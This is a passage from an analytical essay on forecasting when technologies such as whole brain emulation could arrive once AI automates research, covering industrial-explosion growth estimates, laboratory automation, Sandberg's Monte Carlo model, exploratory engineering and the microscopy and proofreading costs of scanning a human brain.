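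Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar rate by a different route. It describes three stages, in which AI first directs human labourers, then robots replace them, and finally tiny machines build things at the molecular scale. In the first stage, it estimates that physical output could grow about tenfold within a few years because workers would become twice as productive, organisations would become three times as productive, and the number of manual workers would double. After that, it estimates that robot factories using current physical technology could copy themselves about once a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expects a faster transition. According to Rodriguez, he thinks superintelligent AI would create a robot economy within months to overcome its lack of physical access.

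These rates apply once the automated factories exist. Binder expects that if AGI arrived today, overall production would take several years to double, because autonomous robots and the machine tools for making them are scarce. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. So if AI took six months to design a technology that needed twice the world's electricity, the power supply would arrive years after the design.

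Most technologies need far less than that. Binder's memo on emulation estimates that building the microscopes for one human brain scan and processing the tissue would take 1,500 to 4,000 workers at the peak, about as many as a single large factory employs. An AI company could hire that many without waiting for the economy to double, although suppliers of some components might take time to catch up. The time needed to build equipment could therefore plausibly delay projects that use a noticeable share of the world's steel or power, but probably not those that need a few thousand instruments.

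Another objection is that some tasks would resist automation and hold up the rest. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone else could move to that task. Jones and Tonetti's formula gave a gain of only about 3.6 times for the same share of tasks. Much of the difference arises because their calculation doesn't move workers between tasks. Binder's figure is more realistic for work that people can learn quickly. It may be too high for dissecting brains, since people from other jobs, such as accounting, would need a lot of training.

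Binder has shown what machines could do if their owners wanted growth and governments allowed it. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. Binder does argue that a ban in one country would move the factories to another. That is reasonable in the long run, but a few years of political resistance would be enough to delay some equipment.

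### Evidence from laboratories

Carroll's coconut is part of his argument about the order in which laboratory work will be automated. He predicts that automation will come task by task, starting with procedures that laboratories repeat on a huge scale, where a purpose-built machine is worth the cost and keeps the results consistent. Most laboratory tasks are in what he calls the long tail. They need care and expertise, but nobody does any one of them often enough to justify a machine. During his doctorate he cloned genes, which robots can now do at scale, but he also froze samples under high pressure, cross-bred plants and measured fabric dyes.

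Carroll expects robots to take over the long tail of lab tasks no sooner than around the time they can do skilled manual work in general, such as plumbing. Until then, scientists would move on to another task when one was automated. If a machine had done all his cloning, he writes, he would have spent the time at the microscope instead. An AI that designs experiments would speed up automation by making more tasks worth automating, but he doesn't expect it to change the order.

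He also describes how automation could indirectly make the long tail even slower. Funders already find it easier to justify projects that produce a lot of data, and automation makes those projects even more attractive. Unusual work done by hand could then lose funding to them, even if both are needed for the same discovery.

This is one scientist's experience and a prediction, not a measurement of how people in laboratories spend their time. It also conflicts with Binder's view less than it seems to, since the scientist and Binder both expect a laboratory's odd jobs to be automated along with other skilled manual work. But Binder thinks general physical skill would follow soon after AGI, in which case people would not have to do those jobs for long. If robots instead learn dexterity one trade at a time, delicate laboratory work could remain a human job for many years.

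Before capable robots arrive, AI could direct human hands, as in the first stage of the industrial explosion Forethought describes. In a trial of 153 novices by Hong and colleagues (February 2026), 5.2% of those with help from recent AI completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. If the groups were about equal in size, those percentages represent four and five people, too few to tell whether AI helped somewhat or got in the way. The trial provides no evidence that advice from a model could turn a beginner into a competent technician.

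The trial used models from the middle of 2025, which are well behind those available now. It also tested novices, whereas a company in a hurry to scan a brain would hire experienced technicians. They already have the manual skill novices lack, and might gain much more from AI advice on which experiment to do next.

### The case for a year or two

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, makes one of the boldest opposing claims. In a passage quoted by Epoch AI, she argues that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would invent technologies radically faster than people could, including more powerful versions of themselves. She thinks they would likely have developed near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology "a year or two into this process", counting from when the superhuman AIs already exist.

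She explained how this could happen in an interview with 80,000 Hours. She expects that by the early 2030s, AI will probably surpass the best human experts at every task they can do remotely. It could then use human labour to build robots for itself. Within perhaps a year or two, those robots could do everything needed to make more AI, from gathering raw materials to running the chip factories. She is very unsure how hard this would be, but thinks large models and lots of data are advancing robotics quickly, as they have other AI.

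Cotra makes the same point in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, by asking what would happen to an industry if everyone in it disappeared. She calls AI "adequate" if the work could continue at all without people, and says it has reached "parity" if losing the AI would slow the work more than losing the people. At "supremacy", the work would go faster without people. She thinks AI research could go from adequacy to parity in about two years and to supremacy within another year. The resulting AI would learn physical skills from far less data than current systems need, so automating chip factories and power plants would mainly require installing AI in enough places and making enough robots.

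In January 2026 Cotra wrote that she doubted regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities. AI companies already automate their own work aggressively, face little regulation, and could buy or replace slow suppliers. She thinks it more likely than not that within ten years AI and its robots could survive and multiply without people. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, thinks that might never happen. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee trace part of their disagreement to the state of humanoid robots and to knowledge that workers have never written down.

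Cotra thinks the general debate about the speed of change persists because each side thinks it can explain the other's mistake. People who expect slow change point out that leading economies have grown by roughly 2% a year for about 150 years, even as electricity and computers arrived, and assume that any story of rapid change leaves out obstacles. People who expect fast change point out that growth was far slower before the Industrial Revolution. They find that the specific obstacles sceptics name might keep growth below 1,000% a year, but give no reason to think it would stay at 2% or even 10%.

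Both sides could be right about a particular technology. Cotra's argument is stronger for shortages of equipment and workers, because robots that build robots would eventually relieve them. It is weaker for tests that must be run one after another. If nanotechnology needed ten rounds of testing and each took two months, the tests would take 20 months and fit within her two years. At six months a round, they would take five years, no matter how many robots were available. She could reply that superhuman AI would need fewer rounds. She may be right, but that is a claim about nanotechnology, and showing how fast robots multiply can't settle it.

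MacAskill and Moorhouse also allow for physical delays in their case for a "technology explosion". They calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow at least 600-fold over that decade. They round this up to 1,000-fold, then multiply by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, which brings the requirement to 10,000-fold. Even in their conservative scenario, research effort grows about ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, about 1,000 times the requirement.

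The weak point in MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument is the factor of ten, which they assume without deriving. It implies that more thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, but if a step has no substitute, even a billion times as much thinking wouldn't replace it. They have a good answer for overall progress, which is that the slowest field doesn't set the average, and a century's worth of progress could come from mathematics, computer science and simulation even if medicine stood still. But their conclusion could be correct and a particular technology, such as a medicine, could still arrive decades of progress later than everything around it.

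### Signs that a technology will be late

The features below follow from these arguments, and nobody should treat them as a tested method of prediction. They differ in how long their effects would last. Dependent tests and fixed rates of growth set a minimum time that even a fully automated economy would find hard to shorten. Shortages of equipment and skilled hands would ease as robots improved. Legal delays are the least predictable, since a government could remove them in a week or keep them for decades. A technology is more likely to arrive late if:

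- Someone has to observe something new, and data from similar cases can't stand in for it.
- The work requires several rounds of testing, each round depends on the last, and each takes weeks or longer. Multiplying the number of rounds by the length of one gives a rough minimum.
- Something has to grow, age, react or travel at a pace that extra equipment doesn't change.
- The project needs much more of some machine, material or source of power than industry now produces.
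- The laboratory work consists of many delicate tasks, none of them common enough to justify its own machine.
- Each attempt uses up something irreplaceable, so researchers have to rehearse on substitutes first.
- Regulators have to approve the work, or members of the public have to volunteer for it.
- Every known route to the technology has at least one of these problems.

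## How the arrival of a future technology is estimated

The signs of lateness can identify likely candidates, but they aren't enough to estimate when a technology would arrive or which of two slow ones would arrive later. Forecasters have estimated this in four main ways. They draw up roadmaps of everything a technology needs, ask scientists which tools are missing, simulate the arrival of uncertain prerequisites, and use known physics to work out what future engineers could build. All four methods were designed for research done by humans, so each needs some adjustment when AI does the research.

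### Roadmaps

A roadmap starts from a goal and works backwards to everything the goal requires. Sandberg and Bostrom break whole brain emulation into twenty capabilities, from preserving tissue without destroying its fine structure to exchanging data between processors fast enough. Their first milestones are finding out how much detail an emulator needs and automating the whole process that turns tissue into a working model. Researchers would then emulate an invertebrate such as a snail, followed by a mouse or rat, a larger mammal, and finally a person. Outsiders can watch for these milestones without knowing when they will come. Once the automated process works, most of the remaining work is applying proven methods to bigger brains.

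Sandberg and Bostrom also consider who has a reason to develop each capability. Computers improve because they have a mass market, and simulated environments improve because video games use them. Progress in microscopes and image processing depends on research budgets and specialised uses. A few capabilities, such as handling huge numbers of tissue blocks or identifying cell types automatically, have little use outside emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom consider these the hardest to forecast, because few researchers work on them. Tissue handling, unlike computer prices, has hardly any past trend for a forecaster to extend.

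*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) concludes that emulation has no obvious bottlenecks, meaning that researchers can make progress on each required technology without first finishing another. One of those technologies can still arrive later than the rest. The roadmap reports that image processing and interpretation were holding up research more than a shortage of scans was, whereas Binder expects the opposite after AGI. A roadmap can therefore describe the prerequisites accurately and still be out of date about which one is furthest behind.

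Marblestone (2025) suggests in *A Beginner's Guide to Scientific Roadmapping* that a technical roadmap should make success measurable, cover every possible route, and identify real limits on each one. He adds that a roadmap to human-level play at Go would have been hard to draw, because nobody knew in advance what a solution would need. A roadmap to brain emulation would meet these tests only in part. The size of a brain and the speed of a microscope put firm limits on scanning, but nobody can list everything neuroscientists still have to discover before they can turn a scan into a working model.

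For gaps like this, Sandberg and Bostrom borrow Nick Szabo's rule that designers of untested technologies should state which of their assumptions nobody has tested and which experiments would test them. This makes a roadmap easier to correct, but it can't be used to estimate how long the missing discoveries would take.

### Surveys of missing capabilities

A roadmap can also leave out a prerequisite because nobody thought of it, which was Alstott's complaint about forecasts for emulation. One way to find omissions is to ask many scientists what they lack, without starting from a particular goal. Convergent Research, a nonprofit that Marblestone co-founded, attempted this with its *Fundamental Development Gap Map v1.0*, a database released in April 2025 after hundreds of conversations with scientists, technologists and people who build organisations. One question it asks scientists, according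 to its *A mission control for frontier technology*, is which tool would unblock their entire field.

The map covers 20 fields. It pairs each gap in research with tools, datasets or technologies that could fill it, and lists people and projects already working on them. The entries include an open dataset of measured properties for millions of material samples, robots that build other robots, and cryosleep for journeys to other stars. Another entry is a map of the connections between the brain and the body's other organs. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that an emulator has to simulate only the brain and some parts of the body, so a forecaster could use that entry to check whether their list is missing something.

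The map doesn't put the gaps in order of arrival. Convergent Research warns that the map is not a comprehensive survey or a prioritised roadmap, and version 1.0 has no urgency ratings. It also focuses on mid-sized projects that a coordinated team could do, so it would tend to miss prerequisites such as doubling the electricity supply.

A gap on the map doesn't necessarily mean that a technology would be late. Marblestone and Gamick, in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, argue that venture capital and industry have little incentive to build research tools that everyone can use, and that even well-funded research centres struggle to assemble engineering teams quickly. Many gaps may therefore exist because no institution wanted to fill them. Cheap AI labour could quickly close some of these, especially where software or a well-organised database is missing, but a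 gap that requires measuring millions of new samples could stay open much longer. To predict from the map which technologies will be late, forecasters would first have to work out why each gap exists.

### Simulating uncertain prerequisites

Sandberg's 2014 model turns a short list of prerequisites into dates. It is a Monte Carlo simulation, which means that a computer draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, works out what would follow, and repeats this many times. Sandberg uses the familiar three: affordable computing, scanning, and enough neuroscience to interpret the scan. Each run has seven steps:

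1. Draw the level of detail that an emulation needs. On average this is the electrical behaviour within each neuron, but some runs need less detail and others need more, such as the chemistry of the cell. The level determines the computing power required, C.
2. Draw a project's computing budget, B, between $1 million and $1 billion. A budget of $1 million to $10 million is as likely as one of $100 million to $1 billion.
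3. Draw a curve, M(t), for the computing power that one dollar buys in year t. Sandberg fits an S-shaped curve to a random sample of historical data, so progress eventually levels off. Computing arrives in the first year when M(t) × B is at least C.
4. Draw the year when serious research on scanning and interpretation begins, some time in the next 30 years.
5. Draw how long scanning takes from that year. The distribution has a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10, and Sandberg turns any negative results into positive ones.
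6. Draw how long the neuroscience takes from the same year, with a standard deviation of 30 years.
7. Take the latest of the three arrival dates as the date of emulation.

For example, one run might require 10¹⁵ million instructions per second and allow a budget of $100 million. Computing would then arrive when a dollar buys 10⁷ million instructions per second, which might happen in 2058. If research starts in 2025 and takes 14 years for scanning and 27 for neuroscience, scanning arrives in 2039 and neuroscience in 2052. Computing is the bottleneck, so emulation arrives in 2058.

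Sandberg ran this procedure 100,000 times. He also tried an older dataset on computing costs, and a version in which computing keeps getting cheaper at a constant rate instead of levelling off.

| | Main version | Older cost data | No levelling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median arrival, if it arrives | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
| Middle half of arrival dates | 2053–2080 | 2047–2074 | 2101–2129 |
| Computing last | 56% | 32% | Usually |
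| Scanning last | 8% | 17% | Rarely |
| Neuroscience last | 35% | 51% | Rarely |
| Computing never good enough | 20% | 51% | Never happens |

Switching to the older data moves the median by only five years, but it changes the most common bottleneck from computing to neuroscience. This casts some doubt on Alstott's claim that forecasters can identify a bottleneck even when they can't predict the date well.

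The switch depends partly on how the runs are counted. With the older data, computing never becomes good enough in 51% of runs, yet it comes last in only 32%, so the 32% must leave out the runs in which emulation never arrives. If we count those runs as held up by computing too, its share rises to about 67%. The same calculation gives about 65% for the main version, assuming Sandberg calculated its shares the same way. Counted like this, computing is the usual constraint with both datasets, and they differ mainly in how often it prevents emulation instead of delaying it.

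Scanning comes last in only 8% of runs in the main version, but this is weak evidence against the claim that microscopes would be the last missing piece, because the low share largely reflects Sandberg's modeling choices. He treats scanning as an engineering project that, like the Human Genome Project, should take about a decade, and he gives neuroscience a much wider range. He also doesn't model the cost of scanning.

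Like Bostrom, Sandberg thinks the amount of warning people get depends on which technology needed for brain emulation arrives last. If computing came last, researchers could emulate small animals well before anyone could emulate a person. If neuroscience came last, the breakthrough could come in a field that outsiders had stopped watching because it seemed stuck. If scanning came last, a few scanned brains might serve as templates for many emulations.

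If scanning or neuroscience came last, there could also be a surplus of cheap computing when emulation arrived. Sandberg calls this overshoot and measures it as the number of emulations that $1 million could run at that point. He chose that price because it is roughly where emulations would start to compete with people. Suppose computing is ready in 2045, neuroscience takes until 2065, and the price of computing halves every two years. A project that could have afforded to run one emulation in 2045 could run about a thousand in 2065.

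When computing comes last, there is no such surplus, and $1 million buys at most one emulation and possibly only a thousandth of one. When something else comes last, the surplus can be enormous. Overshoot is below 1,000 in the most typical half of the runs, but it reaches several billion in the top quarter and 10¹⁶ in the top tenth. The most extreme cases occur when brains are simpler than expected and the breakthrough comes long after computers were powerful enough. Sandberg isn't sure how plausible these cases are.

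He says to take all of the predictions with "a great deal of salt", because in many ways they just combine his own guesses. Running the simulation 100,000 times shows what those guesses imply but doesn't make them more accurate. He finds neuroscience the hardest part to estimate. Nobody will know which past projects it resembles until researchers have learned a lot more about the problem, and by then the comparison will be too late to help. He also assumes that the problem has a solution, and leaves out the likelihood that better scans and progress in neuroscience would speed each other up.

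The economist Robin Hanson made a more specific objection on his blog, Overcoming Bias, after reading an earlier version of the paper. Sandberg's curves level off, so the cost of computing eventually stops falling, and in the version Hanson read it had nearly stopped by about 2040. If emulation is still unaffordable at that point, it stays unaffordable forever. Hanson finds it wildly implausible that factory-made computers would always cost far more than biological brains, which seem far from optimised. He also objects that budgets in the model never grow, which seems to imply that the economy stops growing too.

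The floor does vary implausibly in the later version. By 2100, when nearly all the curves have flattened, the middle 90% of runs range from 1.3 × 10⁹ to 3 × 10⁴⁶ million instructions per second per dollar. At the top of that range, a dollar buys as much computing as about 300 kilograms of matter could do at a physical limit that Sandberg cites. Hanson objects that computing stays too expensive in runs near the bottom.

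In Sandberg's version without levelling off, computing eventually becomes good enough in every run. But the median arrival date moves later, to 2115, because a constant rate fitted to the whole history is slower than the rate since 2000. Sandberg notes that a faster constant rate would make scanning and neuroscience matter more. Hanson gives a good reason to distrust the runs in which emulation never arrives, but even without them, the date and the bottleneck still depend on how fast computing gets cheaper. Growing budgets would help only modestly while prices are falling quickly. If the price halves every two years, a budget ten times as large makes computing affordable less than seven years sooner.

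Sandberg's model predates current AI and doesn't include AI-driven research. An updated model would need a date when AI takes over research and separate speed-ups for chips, scanning and neuroscience. These inputs would be at least as hard to guess as the durations Sandberg started with.

### Exploratory engineering

Sandberg assumes that emulation is possible. For many proposed technologies, the first dispute is over whether anyone could ever build them. Exploratory engineering is a way to answer that question before the tools to build them exist. According to LessWrong's *exploratory engineering*, its designs lead to an understanding of what future manufacturing could produce, rather than to a product as in ordinary engineering.

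Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, using early rockets as an example. In the early twentieth century, nobody had the expertise or metalworking techniques to build a large space vehicle. But people understood the physics of rockets and could estimate the strength and weight of a large aluminium structure, so engineers who studied the matter were confident that multistage rockets could reach orbit.

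Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had done the central calculation in 1903. A rocket gains speed by throwing material out behind it. If the exhaust leaves at speed v, and the rocket's mass is m₀ with fuel and m₁ without, the speed it gains is

Δv = v × ln(m₀/m₁)

To escape the Earth, a rocket must reach about 11.2 kilometres per second, ignoring air resistance and the speed lost to gravity during the climb. Burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, so the rocket must be about 13 times as heavy full as empty. Gunpowder gives roughly 1 kilometre per second, so the rocket would have to be about 73,000 times as heavy full as empty. Anyone can therefore work out, without building either rocket, that the first design is difficult and the second is hopeless.

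Epoch AI points out that Tsiolkovsky was 41 years ahead of the first rocket to reach space, and that the writer Arthur C. Clarke was about 19 years ahead with communications satellites. Clarke proposed three satellites, each staying above a fixed point on the equator, that together could relay radio, television and telephone signals to nearly the whole world.

This kind of analysis shows the least that future engineers should be able to do, since they may find a better design, but it doesn't show when they will do it. For example, Tsiolkovsky's equation would have been just as correct if the first rocket had been built two centuries later.

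Hanson makes this criticism of Drexler's work in *My Critique Of Drexler*, on Overcoming Bias. He accepts that physics allows advanced nanotechnology, which would build products with atomic precision, and he doubts that Drexler's main technical book contains many serious mistakes. But he thinks its conclusions are consistent with a few more centuries of steady progress, or with millennia of slower progress. He guessed that engineers had come 10–30% of the way in the 27 years since Drexler's first book, and that one to three centuries remained. (At a constant pace, about 60 to 240 years would remain.) A commenter replied that the estimate seemed right if human minds did the work, but that machine intelligence could make progress much faster.

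It is hard to say how often exploratory engineering succeeds. Epoch AI admits that it chose rockets and satellites as illustrations, and that the record might look far worse if we could see all the failed attempts. Failures are also harder to recognise than successes. A working satellite proves Clarke right, but if nobody has built an atomically precise factory by 2050, its supporters can still say that physics allows one and that it needs more time. A list of settled cases will therefore tend to contain too many successes. The Oxford Martin School has published an argument that atomically precise manufacturing is in a similar position to rocketry a century ago, but the comparison is less persuasive given that people chose rocketry as the example because it worked.

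### Adding assumptions about AI

In July 2026, Epoch AI proposed combining exploratory engineering with explicit assumptions about AI. The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely. One example is a probe that can land in another star system, copy itself from local materials, and launch the copies at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. Fix some assumptions about the AI. For instance, each AI might be able to replace any remote worker and need as much computing power as one H100, a chip widely used for AI. The number of chips then limits the number of workers.
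3. Estimate how long these AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

The forecaster then changes the assumptions to see how the estimate changes. Suppose a new sensor needs 200,000 person-years of design, then six four-month rounds of tests, then a year of manufacturing. A million AIs working at human speed could finish the design in about ten weeks if they could divide it evenly, and the sensor would arrive after 3.2 years. Making the AIs a hundred times as fast would save only about ten weeks. Using robots to cut manufacturing to three months would alone reduce the total to about 2.5 years, and halving the number of test rounds would alone reduce it to 2.2 years. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a forecaster can find which assumptions matter most. In this example, the number of test rounds affects the arrival date much more than the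 speed of the AIs does.

Epoch AI considers the objection that people have already done this kind of work. Economists have estimated how AI might affect growth, but knowing that AI had made the economy a hundred times larger wouldn't tell us whether anyone could upload a brain. Others point out that fruit flies can double their numbers in days, but this shows only that physical things can multiply very quickly, not that AI-run factories would. Epoch AI finds closer precedents in Armstrong and Sandberg's study of interstellar probes and Binder's design for solar power built by robots, though only Binder's makes explicit assumptions about AI. An older version of the general idea appears in L5 News' *Space and Advanced Technology*, which predicted that AI would make engineers far more productive and that robots would cut the cost of building spacecraft. Epoch AI wants forecasters to put numbers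 on such claims.

The next objection is that the future is too uncertain for such estimates to be useful. Epoch AI replies with the examples of Tsiolkovsky and Clarke. It also argues that its task is in some ways easier than ordinary forecasting, because it mainly has to show that a plausible path exists, given enough resources, rather than predict a date. These arguments support the engineering analysis well, but they give poor support to the third step, estimating how long the work would take. Both examples are evidence that people can do the physics decades in advance, but hardly that they can predict how long development will take, since nobody in 1903 could have derived a wait of 41 years from the rocket equation.

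Superintelligence is difficult to model, so Epoch AI starts by assuming a billion expert-level AIs instead. This approach can show that a technology could arrive early, but it can't show that it must arrive late, because an estimate of fifteen years could mean either that the wait is unavoidable or that the forecaster missed a shortcut.

To argue that a technology would arrive late however capable the AI is, a forecaster has to show how much time it would take even under generous assumptions. The sensor in the example would still take seven months with instant design, a single round of tests and robotic manufacturing. Anyone who expects a much longer wait has to explain why one round of tests couldn't be enough, or why robots couldn't make the sensor quickly.

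## Scanning a human brain

A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres and contains about 86 billion neurons, joined by roughly 170 trillion synapses. Microscopists can already image a tiny piece of brain tissue in enough detail to work out which neurons connect. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the largest piece of human brain imaged in that much detail by late 2025 was about one cubic millimetre. A whole brain is more than a million times that size, and people disagree about how long it would take to scale up microscopy that far once AI does the thinking.

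### Why the images have to be so fine

A synapse is between 200 and 800 nanometres wide (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), so even an ordinary light microscope can show it as a blur. But a wiring map also has to show which neuron each synapse belongs to, so researchers must follow each axon, the thin fibre that carries a neuron's signals, from the cell body to the synapse. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across and lie packed against their neighbours, and the gap between two cells at a synapse is only 20 to 30 nanometres.

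Researchers therefore usually ask for voxels, the three-dimensional version of pixels, that are 10 to 20 nanometres wide. Damon Binder's 2026 memo on emulation uses 15 nanometres, which makes the thinnest axon about three voxels wide. At 50 nanometres the axon would be only one voxel wide, and software could easily confuse it with the fibre next to it. An axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images taken 20 nanometres apart, and if the software loses it in any of them, it may assign every synapse beyond that point to the wrong cell.

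Finer resolution makes a scan much larger, because halving the width of a voxel multiplies the number of voxels by eight. A human brain contains about 1.5 × 10²⁰ voxels at 20 nanometres, 3.6 × 10²⁰ at 15, and 1.2 × 10²¹ at 10. Two forecasters who choose resolutions within the accepted range can therefore disagree eightfold about the number of voxels to scan, even if they agree about microscopes.

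### Electron microscopy

Electron microscopes produced nearly all of the existing synapse-level maps. Technicians pump chemicals through the brain's blood vessels to fix the tissue, which stops it from decaying and preserves its structure. They remove the brain, cut it into pieces, and soak these in osmium or another heavy metal, which makes the cell membranes stand out. A diamond knife then shaves each piece into sections about 30 nanometres thick, or roughly 33,000 sections per millimetre. The microscope scans a beam of electrons across each section and records how the tissue scatters them. In another version, a beam of ions strips away 5 to 20 nanometres of tissue at a time, and the microscope images each newly exposed surface.

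A single beam is slow, so the fastest instruments split it into 91 beams that scan side by side. They can record 3.6 billion voxels per second in bursts, but they average 100 to 200 million per second over a year, including time lost to repairs and changing samples.

Electron microscopes show shapes clearly but reveal little chemistry. Two synapses may look identical but respond differently because they contain different receptors, the proteins that detect a signal from the other cell. Technicians can label specific proteins for an electron microscope, but Binder notes that this works for only one or two proteins in each section.

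### Expansion microscopy

Light microscopes are cheaper and can show many kinds of molecule in different colours, but light waves are too long for them to separate details much closer together than 250 nanometres. Expansion microscopy avoids this limit by enlarging the tissue. Technicians embed fixed tissue in a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies, then loosen the proteins from one another. When they add water, the gel swells evenly in every direction and carries the proteins with it. They can then embed the swollen tissue in more gel and expand it again. Dyes that stick to all proteins show the outlines of the cells, and antibodies mark particular molecules.

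The most relevant demonstration for brain mapping is LICONN, short for light-microscopy-based connectomics. Its developers expanded mouse brain tissue about 16-fold and imaged it with a standard microscope. They resolved details roughly 20 nanometres apart sideways and 50 in depth, and traced neurons about as accurately as the best electron microscopy projects. They also marked several synaptic proteins in the same tissue and trained software to predict the locations of some of them from the cell outlines alone.

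Expanding tissue 16-fold in each direction increases its volume about 4,100-fold, so a human brain would become five cubic metres of wet gel.

### X-rays and barcodes

X-rays pass through several millimetres of tissue, so in principle researchers could image a block of brain without cutting it into thin sections, and image it again if they missed something. They have already used X-rays to see individual synapses, at a resolution better than 40 nanometres. But those samples were only tens of micrometres across, and Binder estimates that imaging a human brain at that speed would take millions of years. X-rays also damage the tissue. The best X-rays come from synchrotrons, large particle accelerators that already have more users than they can serve, and building thousands of synchrotrons would be much harder than building thousands of microscopes.

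Logan Collins has proposed imaging expanded tissue with X-rays. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) summarises his estimate that one purpose-built synchrotron beamline could image a whole human brain in about a year. The estimate is speculative, and tracing neurons might need smaller voxels, better contrast and more time.

DNA barcoding would replace most of the imaging with genetic sequencing. Viruses carry a different random sequence of DNA or RNA into each neuron. Researchers then dissect the brain and look for sequences that occur together, which indicates that their neurons were connected. So far, a single experiment can trace which regions the axons of more than 100,000 neurons reach, but detailed maps of synaptic connections have covered only hundreds of neurons. The viruses also have to infect nearly every neuron in a living brain, and one of the better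 ones reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells when injected into the blood.

A related method uses proteins as the barcodes, so a microscope can read them. E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, gives neurons random combinations of 18 proteins, so each neuron appears in its own combination of colours. If a section is missing or damaged, software can match the colours on either side of the gap. In mouse tissue this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate. The barcodes don't have to be unique. With 25 proteins there are only about 34 million combinations for a human brain's roughly 80 billion neurons, but the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* calculates that just 10 million neurons would share a barcode with a cell they connect to.

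Barcodes could allow brains to be scanned at lower resolution, because software that can recognise a neuron by its colour doesn't need to follow it through every image. If 50-nanometre voxels were enough, a brain scan would need 125 times fewer of them than at 10 nanometres. But a person who wanted to be uploaded would need gene therapy throughout the brain while still alive.

None of these methods works on a living brain. Functional MRI averages over tenths of a millimetre. Two-photon microscopes can resolve about a thousandth of a millimetre in living tissue, but only to a depth of about a millimetre, because tissue scatters light. Binder adds that the scan has to extract petabytes of information, and nobody knows how to get that much out of a living brain without harming it. He concludes that superintelligent AI probably couldn't find a fundamentally better method, though he admits he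 hasn't looked very hard for alternatives. His argument is strong against scanning living brains but weaker against faster ways of scanning dead ones, because dead tissue can be cut up and divided among any number of machines.

### From images to a wiring map

Software has to align the images, decide which voxels belong to the same cell, and find the synapses. Proofreaders have to correct its mistakes, which are mostly splitting one neuron into pieces or joining two together.

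John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues published the first connectome, of a worm with about 300 neurons, in 1986. They traced every neuron by hand. The connectome of an adult fruit fly, which has 140,000 neurons, came nearly forty years later. Researchers have imaged several whole larval zebrafish brains, but as of 2025 they were still proofreading the reconstructions.

Mammals are much further behind. The largest published mouse map covers one cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but by January 2025 people had proofread only about 1,700 of its axons. In the human sample, they had proofread 104 of roughly 16,000 neurons. In a 2026 essay, Max Schons, who led the report these figures come from, still treats a whole mouse connectome as a goal. Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a US National Institutes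 of Health programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse map by 2033.

The expected cost of that map has fallen sharply. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million to image and $7–21 billion to proofread, and that the project could take 17 years. Schons now thinks five years and $100 million could be enough, although elsewhere in the essay he puts the cost of a first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions. Almost all of the reduction since 2023 comes from lower estimates for proofreading.

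Much of his optimism rests on PATHFINDER, a system from Google Research. It generates many ways of joining fragments of neurons, and a second network, trained on thousands of neurons that people had checked, rejects those that produce implausible shapes. In a preprint, its developers reported that this made proofreading 84 times as fast on high-quality images of mouse brain. Other laboratories have yet to show that it does as well on their images.

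Proofreading a human brain would require far more than an 84-fold improvement. Experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron in the human sample, and at that rate a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours. An 84-fold improvement would still leave 3.6 billion hours, or a year's work for 1.8 million people, so proofreading would have to become almost completely automatic. Binder expects AGI to achieve this, which seems reasonable because the task is entirely visual and every correction a person makes can help train the next system.

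The cost per neuron fell from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. This trend can be misleading, because mouse neurons are larger and more complicated, and Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 for each one. To map a human brain for about $1 billion, the total cost would have to fall to one cent per neuron. At the average rate of decline since 1986, going from $100 to one cent would take about 70 years.

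That extrapolation is probably too pessimistic, since manual proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the cost of a large electron microscopy project, and AI could remove nearly all of that cost. But as with Amdahl's law, removing 95% of the total cost makes the work only 20 times cheaper. Further savings would require cheaper imaging.

Computing is a smaller obstacle. Binder estimates that finding all the neurons in a human scan would take about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, or some 33 years on a single H100 chip, and cost under a million dollars. The method LICONN's developers used needs about 100 times as much computation, which would cost $60 million, still little for a project of this size. Storage costs more. The raw images would fill more than two zettabytes, a noticeable fraction of the world's digital storage. Existing compression methods could shrink this about 128-fold, and Binder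 estimates that storing ten exabytes (a hundredth of a zettabyte) in the cloud for a year would cost $2.4 billion.

### Counting the microscopes

Forecasters measure the imaging in scope-years. One scope-year is the output of one microscope running for a year, so a job of 1,000 scope-years could take ten microscopes a century or a thousand microscopes a year.

For electron microscopy, Binder starts from a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres, which he says took 20 microscopes roughly four years to scan. This can't be right as written, because he also says that no mouse connectome exists yet, and the figure in his source is a projection. The arithmetic still works. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a mouse brain contains 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels, and a microscope that records 200 million per second, day and night, records 6.3 × 10¹⁵ in a year. The mouse brain therefore needs about 80 microscope-years,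 and a human brain, at 2,400 times the volume, needs about 190,000.

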